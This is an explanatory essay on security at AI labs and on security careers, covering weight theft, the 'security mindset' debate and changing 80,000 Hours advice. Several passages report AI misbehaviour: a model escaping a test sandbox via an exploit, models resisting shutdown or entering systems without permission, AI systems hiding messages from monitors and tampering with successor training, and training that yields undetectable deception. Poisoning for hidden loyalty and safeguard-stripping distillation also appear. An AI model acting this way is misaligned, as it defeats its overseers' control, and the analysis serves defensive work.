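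Some people thought the push might train people who would go on to break into systems for criminals or an oppressive government. Ladish accepted that attacking skills can be used for good or harm. He wasn't very worried, because the field was already so large and well funded that a few more trainees would hardly change the supply of hackers, and because people in the United States had good incentives to stay within the law.

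Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving listed some deeper objections in a later review of the field, *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. One is that a superintelligent AI would get around any protection, so people should concentrate on making its goals safe. Chaver called this reasonable, but thought security mattered most if AI became dangerous before anyone knew how to do that. The objection also doesn't apply to human thieves, who could steal a model long before it was superintelligent. It is, however, a reason not to rely on a sandbox to hold an AI much cleverer than the people who built it.

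Chaver also mentioned that strong security may concentrate power. Ladish had encountered this problem when considering how a lab could reach SL5, the top level of RAND's 2024 scale. He thought the lab would need the government's help, because government hackers can legally test defences in ways private testers can't and governments can screen staff more thoroughly. Having fewer AI projects would also make them easier to guard. But government help and fewer projects could leave one government in control of an extremely powerful technology, and Ladish was "quite worried" about that. He proposed a partnership between government and industry, with ways to hold the government to account, but admitted that he had no clear plan for it. Anyone who fears a government monopoly more than theft has good reason to want less security than Ladish did.

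The last strategic objection on Chaver's list is the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. The 2023 writer who worried about hardware had explained that a government may attack first if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to build an AI capable of taking over the world. A cyberattack would be tempting because victims need time to trace one. Better security could add to the danger, since a state that can't steal a system may decide to destroy it. Nobody in these exchanges had a good reply, although weak security at a lab also creates reasons for conflict.

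### What came out later

In July 2024, a New York Times report, which The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff that April but didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other police. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

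The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously. Fortune (2024) repeated it shortly afterwards but relied on the Times, so its report isn't separate confirmation. OpenAI's spokesperson and its head of security, Matt Knight, both spoke to the Times, and neither disputed the break-in in the remarks it printed.

If the account is right, Ladish and Heim were correct that someone with modest resources could get into a leading lab. The hacker resembled the Lapsus$ group much more than a state. But the claim that no government was involved rests only on the executives' judgement, and they didn't report the incident, so no law enforcement agency could check. The hacker also took ideas from conversations, which limits on access to weights would not prevent.

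After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" in a podcast interview covered by Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also said that HR had given him a formal warning after he raised the matter with the board.

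OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company told him this was partly because he had taken his security concerns to the board and shared a document it considered sensitive. He denied that the document was sensitive. OpenAI told the Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. His memo is evidence from inside the company, and he wrote it well before he was fired. But he was in a dispute with OpenAI when he described the memo publicly, he wasn't a security engineer, and the newspaper reported his conclusion without listing any weaknesses. Knight said that OpenAI had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. Both men could be right, since a company can spend years on security and still be an easy target for a state.

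Whether the labs neglected security depends largely on the standard used to judge them. In February 2024, Ladish, who had left Anthropic in 2022 and was judging from outside, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and so exposed to well-organised criminals as well as to states. If he was right, their security was roughly what one would expect of similar technology companies. He thought companies had commercial reasons to reach SL3, and in some cases perhaps SL4. SL5 might cost a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it when its rivals did not would fall behind them. By this account, the security that the essays called inadequate was mostly a predictable result of competition.

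The evidence from inside the labs covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. It shows that some of the concern was justified, but it is not enough to rank the labs or judge Google DeepMind's security. The essayists still had to rely on analogies with drones, fighter aircraft and phones to argue that states would target the models.

Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets. He noted that most of the targets on leaked NSA lists had never shown up in public reports of hacking, so a lack of news about stolen models proves little. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that a state had stolen a leading model, and that the public would hear about one such theft in ten, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 47%. But the lack of news doesn't support Ladish's expectation either, and anyone who started at 5% should stay close to 5%.

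He didn't think such a theft would have been a catastrophe yet, because the models of early 2024 weren't dangerous enough. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said much the same to the Times a few months later. When asked whether it would be very harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest model, she answered, "No, probably not", though she said it might speed up a bad actor's work later.

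## Is the "security mindset" of alignment writing the same as the work of a security team?

The recruiting essays gave another reason for wanting security people besides fear of theft. Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that some researchers thought a "security mindset" was important for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also listed it among the things a career changer should ideally have, but didn't explain it. Ladish and Heim gave it a section of their 2022 essay. By then the phrase had two meanings, and a lot of a security team's daily work has little to do with either.

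### Schneier's ants

The security writer Bruce Schneier made the phrase "security mindset" well known, though LessWrong's wiki entry *Security Mindset* leaves its origin open. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box had no ants, only a card for the buyer's address. The friend was surprised that the company would mail ants. Schneier was more interested that it would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card.

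Bruce Schneier argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He suspected that this way of thinking was much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. But he admired a University of Washington course that tried to teach it by having students look for weaknesses in everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after asking only for her last name.

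On the blog Schneier on Security, readers of *The Security Mindset* (2008) objected that any good engineer thinks about failure. One replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people plan for someone trying to cause one. The same reader thought it was often wiser to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be far more common than attacks.

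Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, added to the idea within days in CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies often sent email from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A clever company could have predicted this, but Felten preferred to fix even failures that look harmless, so that nobody has to predict which ones will turn out badly.

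### Yudkowsky's two skills

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) builds on Felten's point through a fictional dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked on alignment, published the essay. Coral divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which she calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is finding the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

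Coral's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. But the computer must find the key to check a password, so an attacker may be able to find it too. Coral would store only a "one-way hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they typed and compares the results. If the file leaks, it doesn't directly reveal any password, though a thief can still scramble guesses and look for a match.

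Coral then asks whether seven keys, hidden in different places, would be safer still. Amber feels that seven wouldn't be much better than two, but can't explain why. Coral explains that an attacker who has read both the password file and a hidden key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which would expose the other keys too.

Yudkowsky thought this skill mattered for AI because optimisation can find rare flaws even without an attacker. Suppose a program accepts a kilobyte of input, and perhaps 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of triggering the flaw, so no one will ever find it by accident. But a search that favours misbehaviour may find it quickly, whether a hacker is running the search or an AI system is looking for ways to score well. Coral says the optimisation matters more than the adversary.

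For practice, Coral suggests writing down why a system is safe without using words like "fail" or "enough". "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two claims that someone could check: every password has at least 50 bits of randomness, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits allow about 1.1 quadrillion passwords, so an attacker with a trillion guesses has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given one. The limit on guesses depends on further claims. If the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, an attacker who keeps 300,000 connections open for a month can make about 780 billion guesses. Coral admits she is "wildly guessing" that the exercise helps.

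People with some security training found problems with the dialogue. A former security consultant wrote that even hashing relies on a bad assumption, because the user still sends the password to the website, where a flaw can expose it before it is hashed. Cryptographers had designed logins that avoid this, but hardly anyone used them. Another commenter passed on a correction to Yudkowsky's claim that the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. The developers sometimes make programs crash on purpose, because stopping is safer than continuing after something suspicious happens.

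A third commenter, who had recently taken a computer security class, doubted that there were two separate skills. The class's exam scores had a single peak, with no gap between students who "had it" and students who didn't. One class can't show much about the rare experts Yudkowsky had in mind, but Yudkowsky offered little evidence for two skills beyond examples and Schneier's remark about teaching.

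### The merchant drones

MIRI published a sequel a day later, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a company that has $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. The founder, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works, and Amber wants Coral to give him some tips.

Coral thinks this is hopeless. Every part of the system that an attacker can influence has to be robust, so nobody can add security at the end. She expects a secure version of a new system to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. For a new operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals with real authority, one of them a cofounder. An adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure and would soon run out of goodwill.

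The title refers to how little a bad project gains from good advice. If the odds against success are a million to one, advice that improves them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to one. The same improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%. Yudkowsky made up the odds for the drones, so they illustrate his view but are not evidence for it.

If he was right, a motivated newcomer can do very little at an AI lab whose leaders don't already care about security. He also thought that people without the skill can't recognise it in others, so an ordinary investor would hire someone who merely talks well about risk. Open Philanthropy's staff had reported a milder form of this problem, saying they struggled to judge candidates.

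One commenter knew of a medical equipment company that had got around this problem by putting a loyal development manager in charge of security. The company sent him to training courses and hacker conferences and let him spend money on consultants. After some years, he could judge the consultants' work and hire good people. At another company, the security staff left because they had too little influence, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have predicted.

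### What the recruiting essays took from this

Ladish and Heim quoted the sequel and argued that building AGI was likely to fail without a serious application of the security mindset. They gave two examples of failing to apply it.

The first is a lab that has trained a model to write code, doesn't know how capable it is, and decides that running it in a Docker container is safe enough. A container separates a program from others on the same machine, but they all share the core of the operating system. The lab is therefore assuming that the model can't find a flaw in that core, even though it is unsure of the model's abilities. An escape is less far-fetched than it was in 2022. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's model Mythos got out of an isolated test computer during training, used a moderately sophisticated exploit to get online, and sent an email.

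In the second example, researchers have a tool that reads a model's internal state and shows when the model says something it represents as false. They use the tool's output to train the model to avoid falsehoods. The training rewards any change that stops the tool from flagging a statement. The model might become honest, or it might start to represent falsehoods in a way the tool can't detect. The researchers can no longer tell which has happened, because they trained the model against the only tool they had for detecting lies.

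A security engineer would recognise the container problem immediately. The lie detector is further from ordinary security work, because there is no intruder and the fix depends on how training changes a model. An experienced engineer might well ask the right suspicious question, but would need a machine learning researcher's help to answer it. Ladish and Heim hoped that more contact between the two fields would help AI researchers build the skill, but they didn't point to any alignment result from such contact.

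### The daily work

Zabel and Muehlhauser's list of what a security expert would do is more mundane. The expert works out who might attack and what they would want, decides which defences matter most, and judges how much protection is feasible for a given level of acceptable risk. Someone then has to put the defences in place, maintain and audit them. This means keeping a list of the organisation's machines and data, removing access that people don't need, installing updates that fix known flaws ("patching"), recording who does what, and responding when something looks wrong.

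A lot of this work takes persistence more than insight. The commenter who had taken the security class described two former employers. One had suffered a serious data breach and paid expensive consultants to review its code, but it didn't hire a security team or take a basic step that would have stopped the same flaw from coming back. At the other, attackers exploited a web page because an engineer had used the ordinary command for printing text instead of the safe one. Anyone could have searched the code for the ordinary command, but nobody had. The commenter blamed incentives, since nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack that no one hears about.

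Security teams also accept some risks, which can look careless to someone who has just read Yudkowsky. A commenter on the sequel, who had worked for a consulting firm that helped companies prevent identity theft, wrote that banks could lose less to fraud each year if they did everything their security experts wanted. But the losses are a small part of their costs and they can reimburse customers, so they may be right to spend the money on something else. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower version of this. His character Coral says it is reasonable to fix bugs as they appear if the software holds nothing valuable and can't hurt anyone.

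The fraud argument is much weaker for model weights. A bank sees thousands of small thefts, so it knows roughly what they cost and can spend more on security if losses rise. A lab may not see any theft of its weights until one does serious harm, and it can't get the weights back or compensate the world for the consequences. It still has to set a security budget, but has to base it on guesses.

Some teachers treat the mindset and the budgeting as parts of one subject. Students on a university course, *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, read Yudkowsky's first dialogue and a critique of Schneier. They start from the premise that perfect security doesn't exist, so security means analysing risk. They also discuss how people can make use of the mindset by listing threats systematically, when it might otherwise lead them to see strange dangers everywhere.

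### One cluster, two approaches

Suppose a lab keeps the weights of a two-terabyte model on a cluster of linked computers that also handles customers' requests. Sixty employees can log in to the cluster.

A security team doing its usual work would first look for every copy of the weights, and might find a forgotten one on a test machine. It would cut the sixty logins to the fifteen that people need, install overdue updates, and set an alarm for large transfers. It would rehearse what to do if the alarm went off at night. It might keep an old backup program for another three months because replacing it would interrupt research and the risk seemed small.

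All of this makes theft harder, and the team could do most of it within weeks. But the team could finish the whole list without noticing that its defences all depend on the same thing, as with the seven hidden keys. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of four defences. If they are independent, the attacker gets past all four once in 10,000 attempts. If one administrator's account can switch off all four, and the attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over, the overall risk is slightly above 5%, about 500 times higher.

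Someone using Yudkowsky's method would start with the claim "nobody can copy the weights" and ask what assumptions it depends on. There might be a long list of them, about software, passwords and staff. They could remove many of these assumptions by sending all traffic out of the cluster through a simple device that allows only two gigabytes a day. An intruder who controlled every computer inside would then need 1,000 days to send out a two-terabyte file of weights. Two gigabytes holds roughly 300 million words of answers, which might be enough for a small service but not for a very popular one.

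The new design has its own assumptions: the device works, nobody can carry out a disk, and the thief can't shrink the file much. If the thief can make the file ten times smaller, stealing it takes 100 days instead of 1,000. The design also doesn't stop a former employee whose login still works from sabotaging the model. While engineers build the device, the weights stay on the old cluster, where the forgotten copy and the overdue updates matter a great deal.

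A good security team would do both. RAND's security experts had already put limits on output at SL4, so the hardware limit isn't an idea from alignment writing. Hashing passwords was also standard practice long before 2017. The skill Yudkowsky called deeper is roughly what a senior security architect uses to design a system, and it is a small part of the whole team's work. Someone who has read a lot of alignment writing may have a taste for this part of the job without being able to do the rest.

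### Is machine learning like computer security at all?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher more optimistic than Yudkowsky, rejected the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a response to a podcast in which Yudkowsky had said that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope saw no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which alignment research will work. A security engineer faces someone who is looking for flaws, but a researcher training a model to have good values usually doesn't, because training is a mathematical process with no intent to outwit anyone.

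He agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he thought the real task was to avoid creating one, and that researchers had made enormous progress on this. Early in its training, a language model may learn a shortcut that happens to fit a few examples. After seeing much more text, it tends to learn the rule that people had in mind, without anyone having to defend against the shortcut as if it were an attack.

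One commenter replied that training searches for a program that scores well and does not rule out one that does so for the wrong reason. Researchers therefore need to be suspicious when they choose the data and the scoring rule, before any adversary exists. Pope had also written that a security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising children with good values. The commenter, who lived with three small children, offered childproofing as a counterexample.

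Pope's distinction is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem for the researchers with the lie detector. Nobody in that example wants to deceive them, yet the training can still produce a model that deceives them. This is why Yudkowsky had put optimisation ahead of adversaries. How often training goes wrong in this way is still disputed, and analogies with passwords can't settle it. The commenter thought that most ways of training a powerful AI would miss the target, while Pope thought that present methods were already getting closer to it.

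Another critic pointed out that machine learning tolerates changes that would break a secure system. A researcher can double the size of a model or swap one model for another, and it often still works, whereas reordering the steps in a password scheme may make it useless. The critic also thought security people notice failures and overlook successes. Someone on the other side cited the many "jailbreaks" of ChatGPT, inputs that get it to say things its developer tried to prevent. These jailbreaks show that a model can behave well for nearly all users and still fail when someone looks for a weakness, as Yudkowsky's example of the kilobyte input would suggest.

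Very little of this affects the case for protecting AI labs. A thief is an intelligent adversary whether or not training resembles one, so someone could accept all of Pope's argument and still want a much larger security team at Anthropic. The argument weakens only the second reason for recruiting security people, that they would improve alignment research.

### Reinventing known methods

By 2026, 80,000 Hours was giving a more practical version of that second reason. It told security professionals that they might save colleagues in AI safety from "reinventing the wheel". Its example was AI control, which is research on preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. It said that much of the early work in that field had missed useful ideas from sandboxing, which security engineers had developed for related problems.

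80,000 Hours also listed methods that AI safety had adapted from security. One was access control, which sets what each user may do according to their job or circumstances. For instance, an AI agent that fixes bugs in a website doesn't need to read model weights. Another was data loss prevention, which looks for sensitive files leaving an organisation.

80,000 Hours made the claim in a footnote to a page that encourages people to enter the field, and didn't name the papers or say how much time their authors had wasted. The claim is still plausible, because few leaders in AI safety had hands-on security experience. But it describes a different gap from the one Yudkowsky worried about. Researchers in AI control are already suspicious, since they assume that the model may be working against them. They lacked knowledge of existing techniques, which Schneier had thought was easier to teach than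 suspicion.

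## How did the career advice change from 2022 to 2026?

80,000 Hours published its career review of information security on 18 December 2022, three and a half years after Zabel and Muehlhauser made their case. In *Information security in high-impact areas*, Bloomfield (2022) explained to people with no background in security why they might want to enter the field and how. Jarrah Bloomfield is apparently the Jarrah who told the stories about contractors and cyber insurance, and Ladish contributed to the review. Four months after publishing it, 80,000 Hours made security a priority path. By June 2026 it was offering a different review, "AI security", mainly for people already working in security.

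| | Review, December 2022 | Priority decision, April 2023 | "AI security" review, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Altruistic people, including students and IT workers new to security | Newsletter readers with some technical ability | People who have security experience or can gain it quickly |
| Employers | AI labs, biorisk researchers, grantmakers and governments, mostly as types | AI labs and biology labs, as types | Frontier developers, plus named bodies such as RAND, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute |
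| Entry route | A degree or junior IT job, a few years somewhere with good security, then a move to important work | A link to the 2022 review | Apply now; newcomers should specialise quickly or join a fellowship |
| Strength | A "promising avenue" with underrated roles | Among the highest-impact paths 80,000 Hours had researched | "Recommended" for experienced people, and possibly their most impactful option |

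The 2026 advice is at least as strong as the 2023 advice for someone with ten years in security, but weaker for a student. 80,000 Hours still thought newcomers had a few good options.

### From election campaigns to AI

Bloomfield began with the 2016 US presidential election, when Hillary Clinton's campaign chair, John Podesta, received an email telling him to change his Gmail password. A campaign aide wrote that the email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Podesta or someone on his staff clicked a link in the email, which gave Russian intelligence access to about 60,000 emails. Bloomfield thought the leaks might have contributed to Clinton's defeat. If so, one person's mistake at an important organisation had enormous consequences, and the same could happen at a foundation, a biology lab or an AI developer.

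AI was a fairly small part of this review. AI labs were one example of organisations with dangerous secrets, alongside biorisk researchers and grantmakers, and two short paragraphs were about making AI safe. In the June 2023 audio version, a section on the security of advanced AI systems takes up just over one of the twenty minutes. The EA Forum copy lacks that section, so 80,000 Hours probably added it after December. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours describing the review as recently updated in April 2023.

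The April announcement gave AI and pandemics equal weight. 80,000 Hours feared that someone would steal the instructions for making a virus or the details of a powerful AI model. It had spoken to many people at important organisations, particularly AI labs, who often said that security jobs were hard to fill, but it didn't name the labs or say how many vacancies they had. Its other evidence of demand was a US government forecast that employment of security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031, but most of those analysts work for ordinary companies.

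By 2026 the advice from 80,000 Hours mentioned biology only where AI was involved, such as a terrorist using an AI model to design a virus. The advice now opened with Anthropic's decision that April to delay the release of Mythos, a model that could find flaws in widely used software. The Firefox team had fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year. 80,000 Hours called ordinary cybersecurity jobs that merely use AI tools useful but not its focus.

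The best documented cause of this narrowing is a change of strategy at 80,000 Hours. In 2025, it announced that it would focus on the arrival of AGI because it thought frontier developers could plausibly build AGI by 2030. It would keep its old articles online but publish almost nothing new on subjects that didn't help AI go well. The announcement didn't mention security careers, but it is fairly safe to infer that the new strategy affected the security review, since a new review of how to protect biology labs would have had trouble meeting the new standard unless it also related to AI.

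One reader of the announcement thought 80,000 Hours should have launched its AI work under a separate name. The reader doubted that newer projects could soon replace an adviser with thirteen years of experience and the community's trust, and added that people working on nuclear weapons and pandemics would still matter if AGI was five years away. 80,000 Hours answered that it had to decide how to use the staff and website it already had. In security, the change mainly disadvantages small biology and grantmaking organisations, which were half of the original case for security work and now get less attention.

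The narrowing also weakens one of Bloomfield's arguments. In 2022 Bloomfield called security a fairly safe choice for people worried about doing harm by accident. Preventing an attack is usually good even if the employer isn't, because a break-in often hurts outsiders, such as customers whose private details the company holds. This argument works well for a bank or an online shop, but good security at an AI lab also protects the lab's lead and profits, and someone who thinks the lab is reckless may not want to protect those. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours gave working at an AI company as an example of a job where a person could do a lot of accidental harm. Its AI security review listed more practical downsides: working with little supervision, and building things that might not get much use.

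### From training newcomers to recruiting professionals

Bloomfield's advice was open to people with almost any background. A student could take computing courses and look for a security job in the final year, and someone without a degree could begin on a help desk. Bloomfield suggested practising on websites that set hacking puzzles, building and securing a web server at home, and perhaps taking a certificate such as CompTIA Security+. The next step was a few years at a technology company, bank or specialist security firm, because small altruistic organisations often could not train anyone. Karnofsky's list of useful jobs on his blog Cold Takes was similarly open. For information security, he asked for expertise or a willingness to start in a junior role, probably outside AI.

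In 2026, 80,000 Hours advised experienced people to start applying immediately. It thought they could learn what they needed about AI on the job, whereas an AI specialist would need years to become good at security. Newcomers could still pick one narrow subject, such as a way of verifying hardware, or join a research fellowship.

By 2026, 80,000 Hours favoured finding security experts first and teaching them about AI afterwards, which reversed part of the original argument for recruiting altruists. In 2022 Bloomfield wrote that a person who understood an employer's cause could do much more good than another potential hire. The 2023 announcement said that many organisations wanted people who cared about reducing catastrophic risk. The 2026 advice listed a focus on catastrophic risk only as one of "a few other things that help", along with the right to work in the United States and the ability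 to get a security clearance.

The advice had not yet changed in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours released a compilation of podcast interviews that encouraged beginners. DasSarma recommended hacking puzzles for young people, and Schneier told a hypothetical 25-year-old graduate to "take a random path" through the field and see what was interesting. Rob Wiblin, the host, said the 80,000 Hours job board listed security jobs from junior to senior. Some of the interviews were years old, but 80,000 Hours evidently still thought the advice worth repeating.

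80,000 Hours' shorter timeline for AGI probably explains much of the later change in its advice. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2023 and then spent three years learning at a bank would be ready for a job at an AI lab in 2030, the year by which 80,000 Hours thought AGI might arrive. In the 2026 review, it gave urgency as a reason to hire people who already thought like attackers. It also reported that the field had far more junior than senior people. The earlier advice may have contributed to that imbalance, but 80,000 Hours gave no figures on where the junior people had come from.

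A change of authors is a less likely explanation for the narrower advice to newcomers. 80,000 Hours thanked Bloomfield, who wrote the original advice, for help with the 2026 review.

In the 2025 compilation, Karnofsky described another way the advice could go out of date. He thought AI might eventually become so important that AI companies could hire the best security people in the world, though he considered this still far off when he gave the interview. Newly trained altruists would then have to compete with those people for jobs.

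### From keeping thieves out to containing AI and checking treaties

In 2022 Bloomfield wrote that security skills could reduce the risk of an advanced AI causing a disaster, but he didn't describe the work. 80,000 Hours had divided the field into three parts by 2026: protecting AI from outside attackers, containing AI systems that might misbehave, and checking whether companies and governments follow rules about AI.

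Even defending against outsiders had come to involve more than protecting the weights. An attacker might poison training data to give a model a lasting "secret loyalty" to them. Attackers can also "distil" a model, using its answers to train a copy with similar abilities but without the safeguards. Distillation is hard to defend against because the attacker may look like an ordinary customer and never access the weights.

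Containment treats an AI system as a possible insider threat. A system that writes a company's code may be able to use more of the company's internal systems than any employee, and act across them faster than anyone can intervene. Two such AI systems might also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, which monitoring designed for people could easily miss. AI developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training.

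Verification is further from what most corporate security teams do. If two governments agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, each needs to know where the other's advanced chips are and what they are being used for. A chip could hold a secret key in a protected part of its circuits and use it to sign a message giving its identity and location. A registry would check the signature, and tamper-evident packaging would show whether somebody had moved the chip or tried to extract the key. Testers would then try to fool the system, as a government might. Unlike in an ordinary company, the computer's owner may be the one trying to defeat its defences, and has the machine in its own building.

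80,000 Hours gave much more prominence to using cryptography to check whether rivals keep their promises to each other, which Zabel and Muehlhauser had already suggested. Containment work grew because models could act on their own by 2026. 80,000 Hours cited cases in which they had resisted shutdown or got into systems without permission, and few such cases were known in December 2022.

Abbey Chaver may also have influenced the review. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, she named five neglected problems, including verifying computing power, using untrusted AI labour safely, and detecting AI systems running without authorisation. 80,000 Hours thanked her in its acknowledgements, and the review's three areas largely overlap with her list. But 80,000 Hours didn't simply adopt the list, since it recommended red-teaming of AI and tests of models' hacking abilities, which Chaver thought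 were already relatively well funded and staffed. It may have reached the shared topics through other people.

Different training is also useful in the new areas. Bloomfield recommended a broad knowledge of laptops, cloud services, applications and user accounts, which suits someone who will be the only security specialist at a nonprofit. 80,000 Hours thought in 2026 that the shortage was worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Someone who followed the 2022 advice and spent three years defending a bank's network could help protect a lab from thieves, but would have a lot to learn before designing a tamper-proof chip.

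### Objections to the advice

The conference mentor who warned of an oversupply called security a great career choice but worried that people were abandoning other useful work for it. The mentor mentioned the community's increased attention to security that year, which suggests the warning dates from 2023 or later.

The argument is that most security comes from people who aren't security specialists. An experienced cloud engineer who sets up servers properly leaves fewer vulnerabilities. The mentor thought an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff. Organisations working on AI risk also needed engineers to run the cloud systems where they tested models. Retraining an engineer as a security specialist might therefore make security worse, and the engineer would lose years of progress in a useful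 career.

This argument is persuasive for a nonprofit with twenty employees, which can't afford many specialists. A frontier developer already employs many engineers, so another engineer may add less than another security specialist would. The mentor was worried about the mix of skills among people who wanted to work on AI risk, but gave no numbers for it. The mentor did not mean that trained people would be unemployed; Schneier had spoken of hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs in the United States alone.

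One commenter on Bloomfield's review, who had spent more than six years building security software, partly in the Israeli army, wrote that asking how to get into information security is a bit like asking how to get into "working on computers". The jobs include writing an antivirus program, checking that a company has installed it correctly, persuading a chief executive to ban most browser extensions, and enforcing that ban on a hundred laptops within a week. The commenter thought altruistic organisations mostly needed defenders and people who could set up existing products, and warned against spending years learning to attack systems as preparation for defending them. Karnofsky also stressed that security was many different jobs, and admitted that he and Wiblin had oversimplified it. A general call for "more security people" can therefore produce many people with the wrong skills. The 2026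 review was more specific about which skills were scarce, though there is no evidence that this comment was the reason.

Another commenter questioned how many altruists the field needed. If the problem was that outside experts didn't understand an organisation's mission, the commenter argued, a few people could advise many organisations on choosing and briefing contractors. Bloomfield had already suggested leaving narrow technical tasks, such as installing a security product, to contractors. The commenter's model fits small organisations with similar needs, but a lab that guards model weights needs people who, unlike visiting advisers, are there every day and have the authority to stop a risky project.

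Hans, who acted on the recommendation, described a bad result in *Information security: become a hacker, not a consultant*. He had been pleased to learn that security was a promising way to do good, and quickly got a job at a large consulting company. Over a year and five projects, he saw colleagues score clients' defences from one to five without a sound method, then do elaborate arithmetic with the scores. Some reports called a system insecure mainly because it lacked a particular product. He learned little he considered useful for important problems, and advised others to teach themselves through practical hacking.

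Bloomfield had listed consulting among the places where a beginner could learn a lot, but had warned about "security theatre", work that satisfies a regulation without making anyone safer. Hans admitted that five projects were a small sample and that he had been a junior employee. Someone at a large European energy company agreed with him about consultants but defended certificates that require a candidate to break into real systems. Hans's experience is therefore a better argument for choosing the first employer carefully than for avoiding all formal training.

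### The missing numbers

Hans got a security job after hearing the recommendation, but 80,000 Hours didn't report in 2022, 2023 or 2026 how many others had done the same. It could have asked, since it ran the form attached to the 2019 post and advised people one-to-one. In March 2025 it counted 91 security-related openings among the 825 on its job board, or about 11%. That figure shows what employers wanted at the time, but not how many of the jobs went to people who had changed career on 80,000 Hours' advice, or how many of those people would have gone into security anyway.

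80,000 Hours also never estimated how many security experts would be enough, whereas Zabel and Muehlhauser had guessed how many the work would need in 2019 and ten years later. 80,000 Hours told readers in 2023 that each talented newcomer could add a lot of value, and in 2026 that there was a shortage of people throughout the field. Without an estimate, a student who read both this advice and the mentor's warning had no good way to tell which applied to them.

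## Why is it slow to turn a motivated newcomer into a security expert?

The imbalance between junior and senior people that 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 is a sign that experienced security people remain scarce even when many newcomers want to enter the field. Recruiting more beginners does little to relieve this shortage for years, because beginners have to learn from the few experienced people available.

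### A book club with an entry requirement

In March 2023, Jason Clinton was leading the Chrome infrastructure security team at Google. He had built the team partly by recruiting good software engineers who were interested in security but didn't yet work in it, then training them in an 18-month programme. He invited effective altruists to take the first five months of the programme as a book club. It was due to start on 1 April, and he moved to Anthropic that month.

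The book was Google's manual, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. Every two weeks, members would read two chapters and discuss them for an hour by video, with about 11 meetings over 22 weeks. Clinton estimated one to two hours of reading per meeting, for a total of 22 to 33 hours including the discussions. One reader couldn't see how this amounted to five months of training. Clinton explained that the club covered only the theory. His trainees at Google had also done practical work and shadowed security reviews, in which engineers look for weaknesses in a system. He expected club members to practise on their own.

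Someone who works forty hours a week for 18 months puts in about 3,100 hours, and the club's reading and meetings take about 1% of that time. Clinton told readers that the club wouldn't be enough to change careers, though he called it a significant first step.

He wanted people with about three years' experience engineering real systems, though he thought someone with a master's degree and no practical experience might also be ready. But when a reader asked which parts would be too hard for recent graduates, he replied, "Unfortunately, all of it." The discussions would move quickly from the book's ideas to working systems and the organisations that run them, and he thought only people with a few years around both could follow. That ruled out most of the students and help-desk workers whom Bloomfield's career review had encouraged a few months earlier.

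The invitation was popular. It has 170 points on the EA Forum's *Information security* page, and people in the United States, Britain and Australia signed up before the club began. Readers later asked how the first round had gone and whether there would be another. Clinton doesn't answer either question in his comments on the forum. Someone published notes on the book's first chapter, but there seems to be no public record of how many people finished the club or went on to work in security.

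The club is evidence of little more than interest. The programme at Google is better evidence that engineers can move into security, although Clinton, who ran it, said only that it had been successful, not how many people had started or dropped out. His trainees were also good enough to work at Google, and they worked alongside experts every day.

### What a course can't provide

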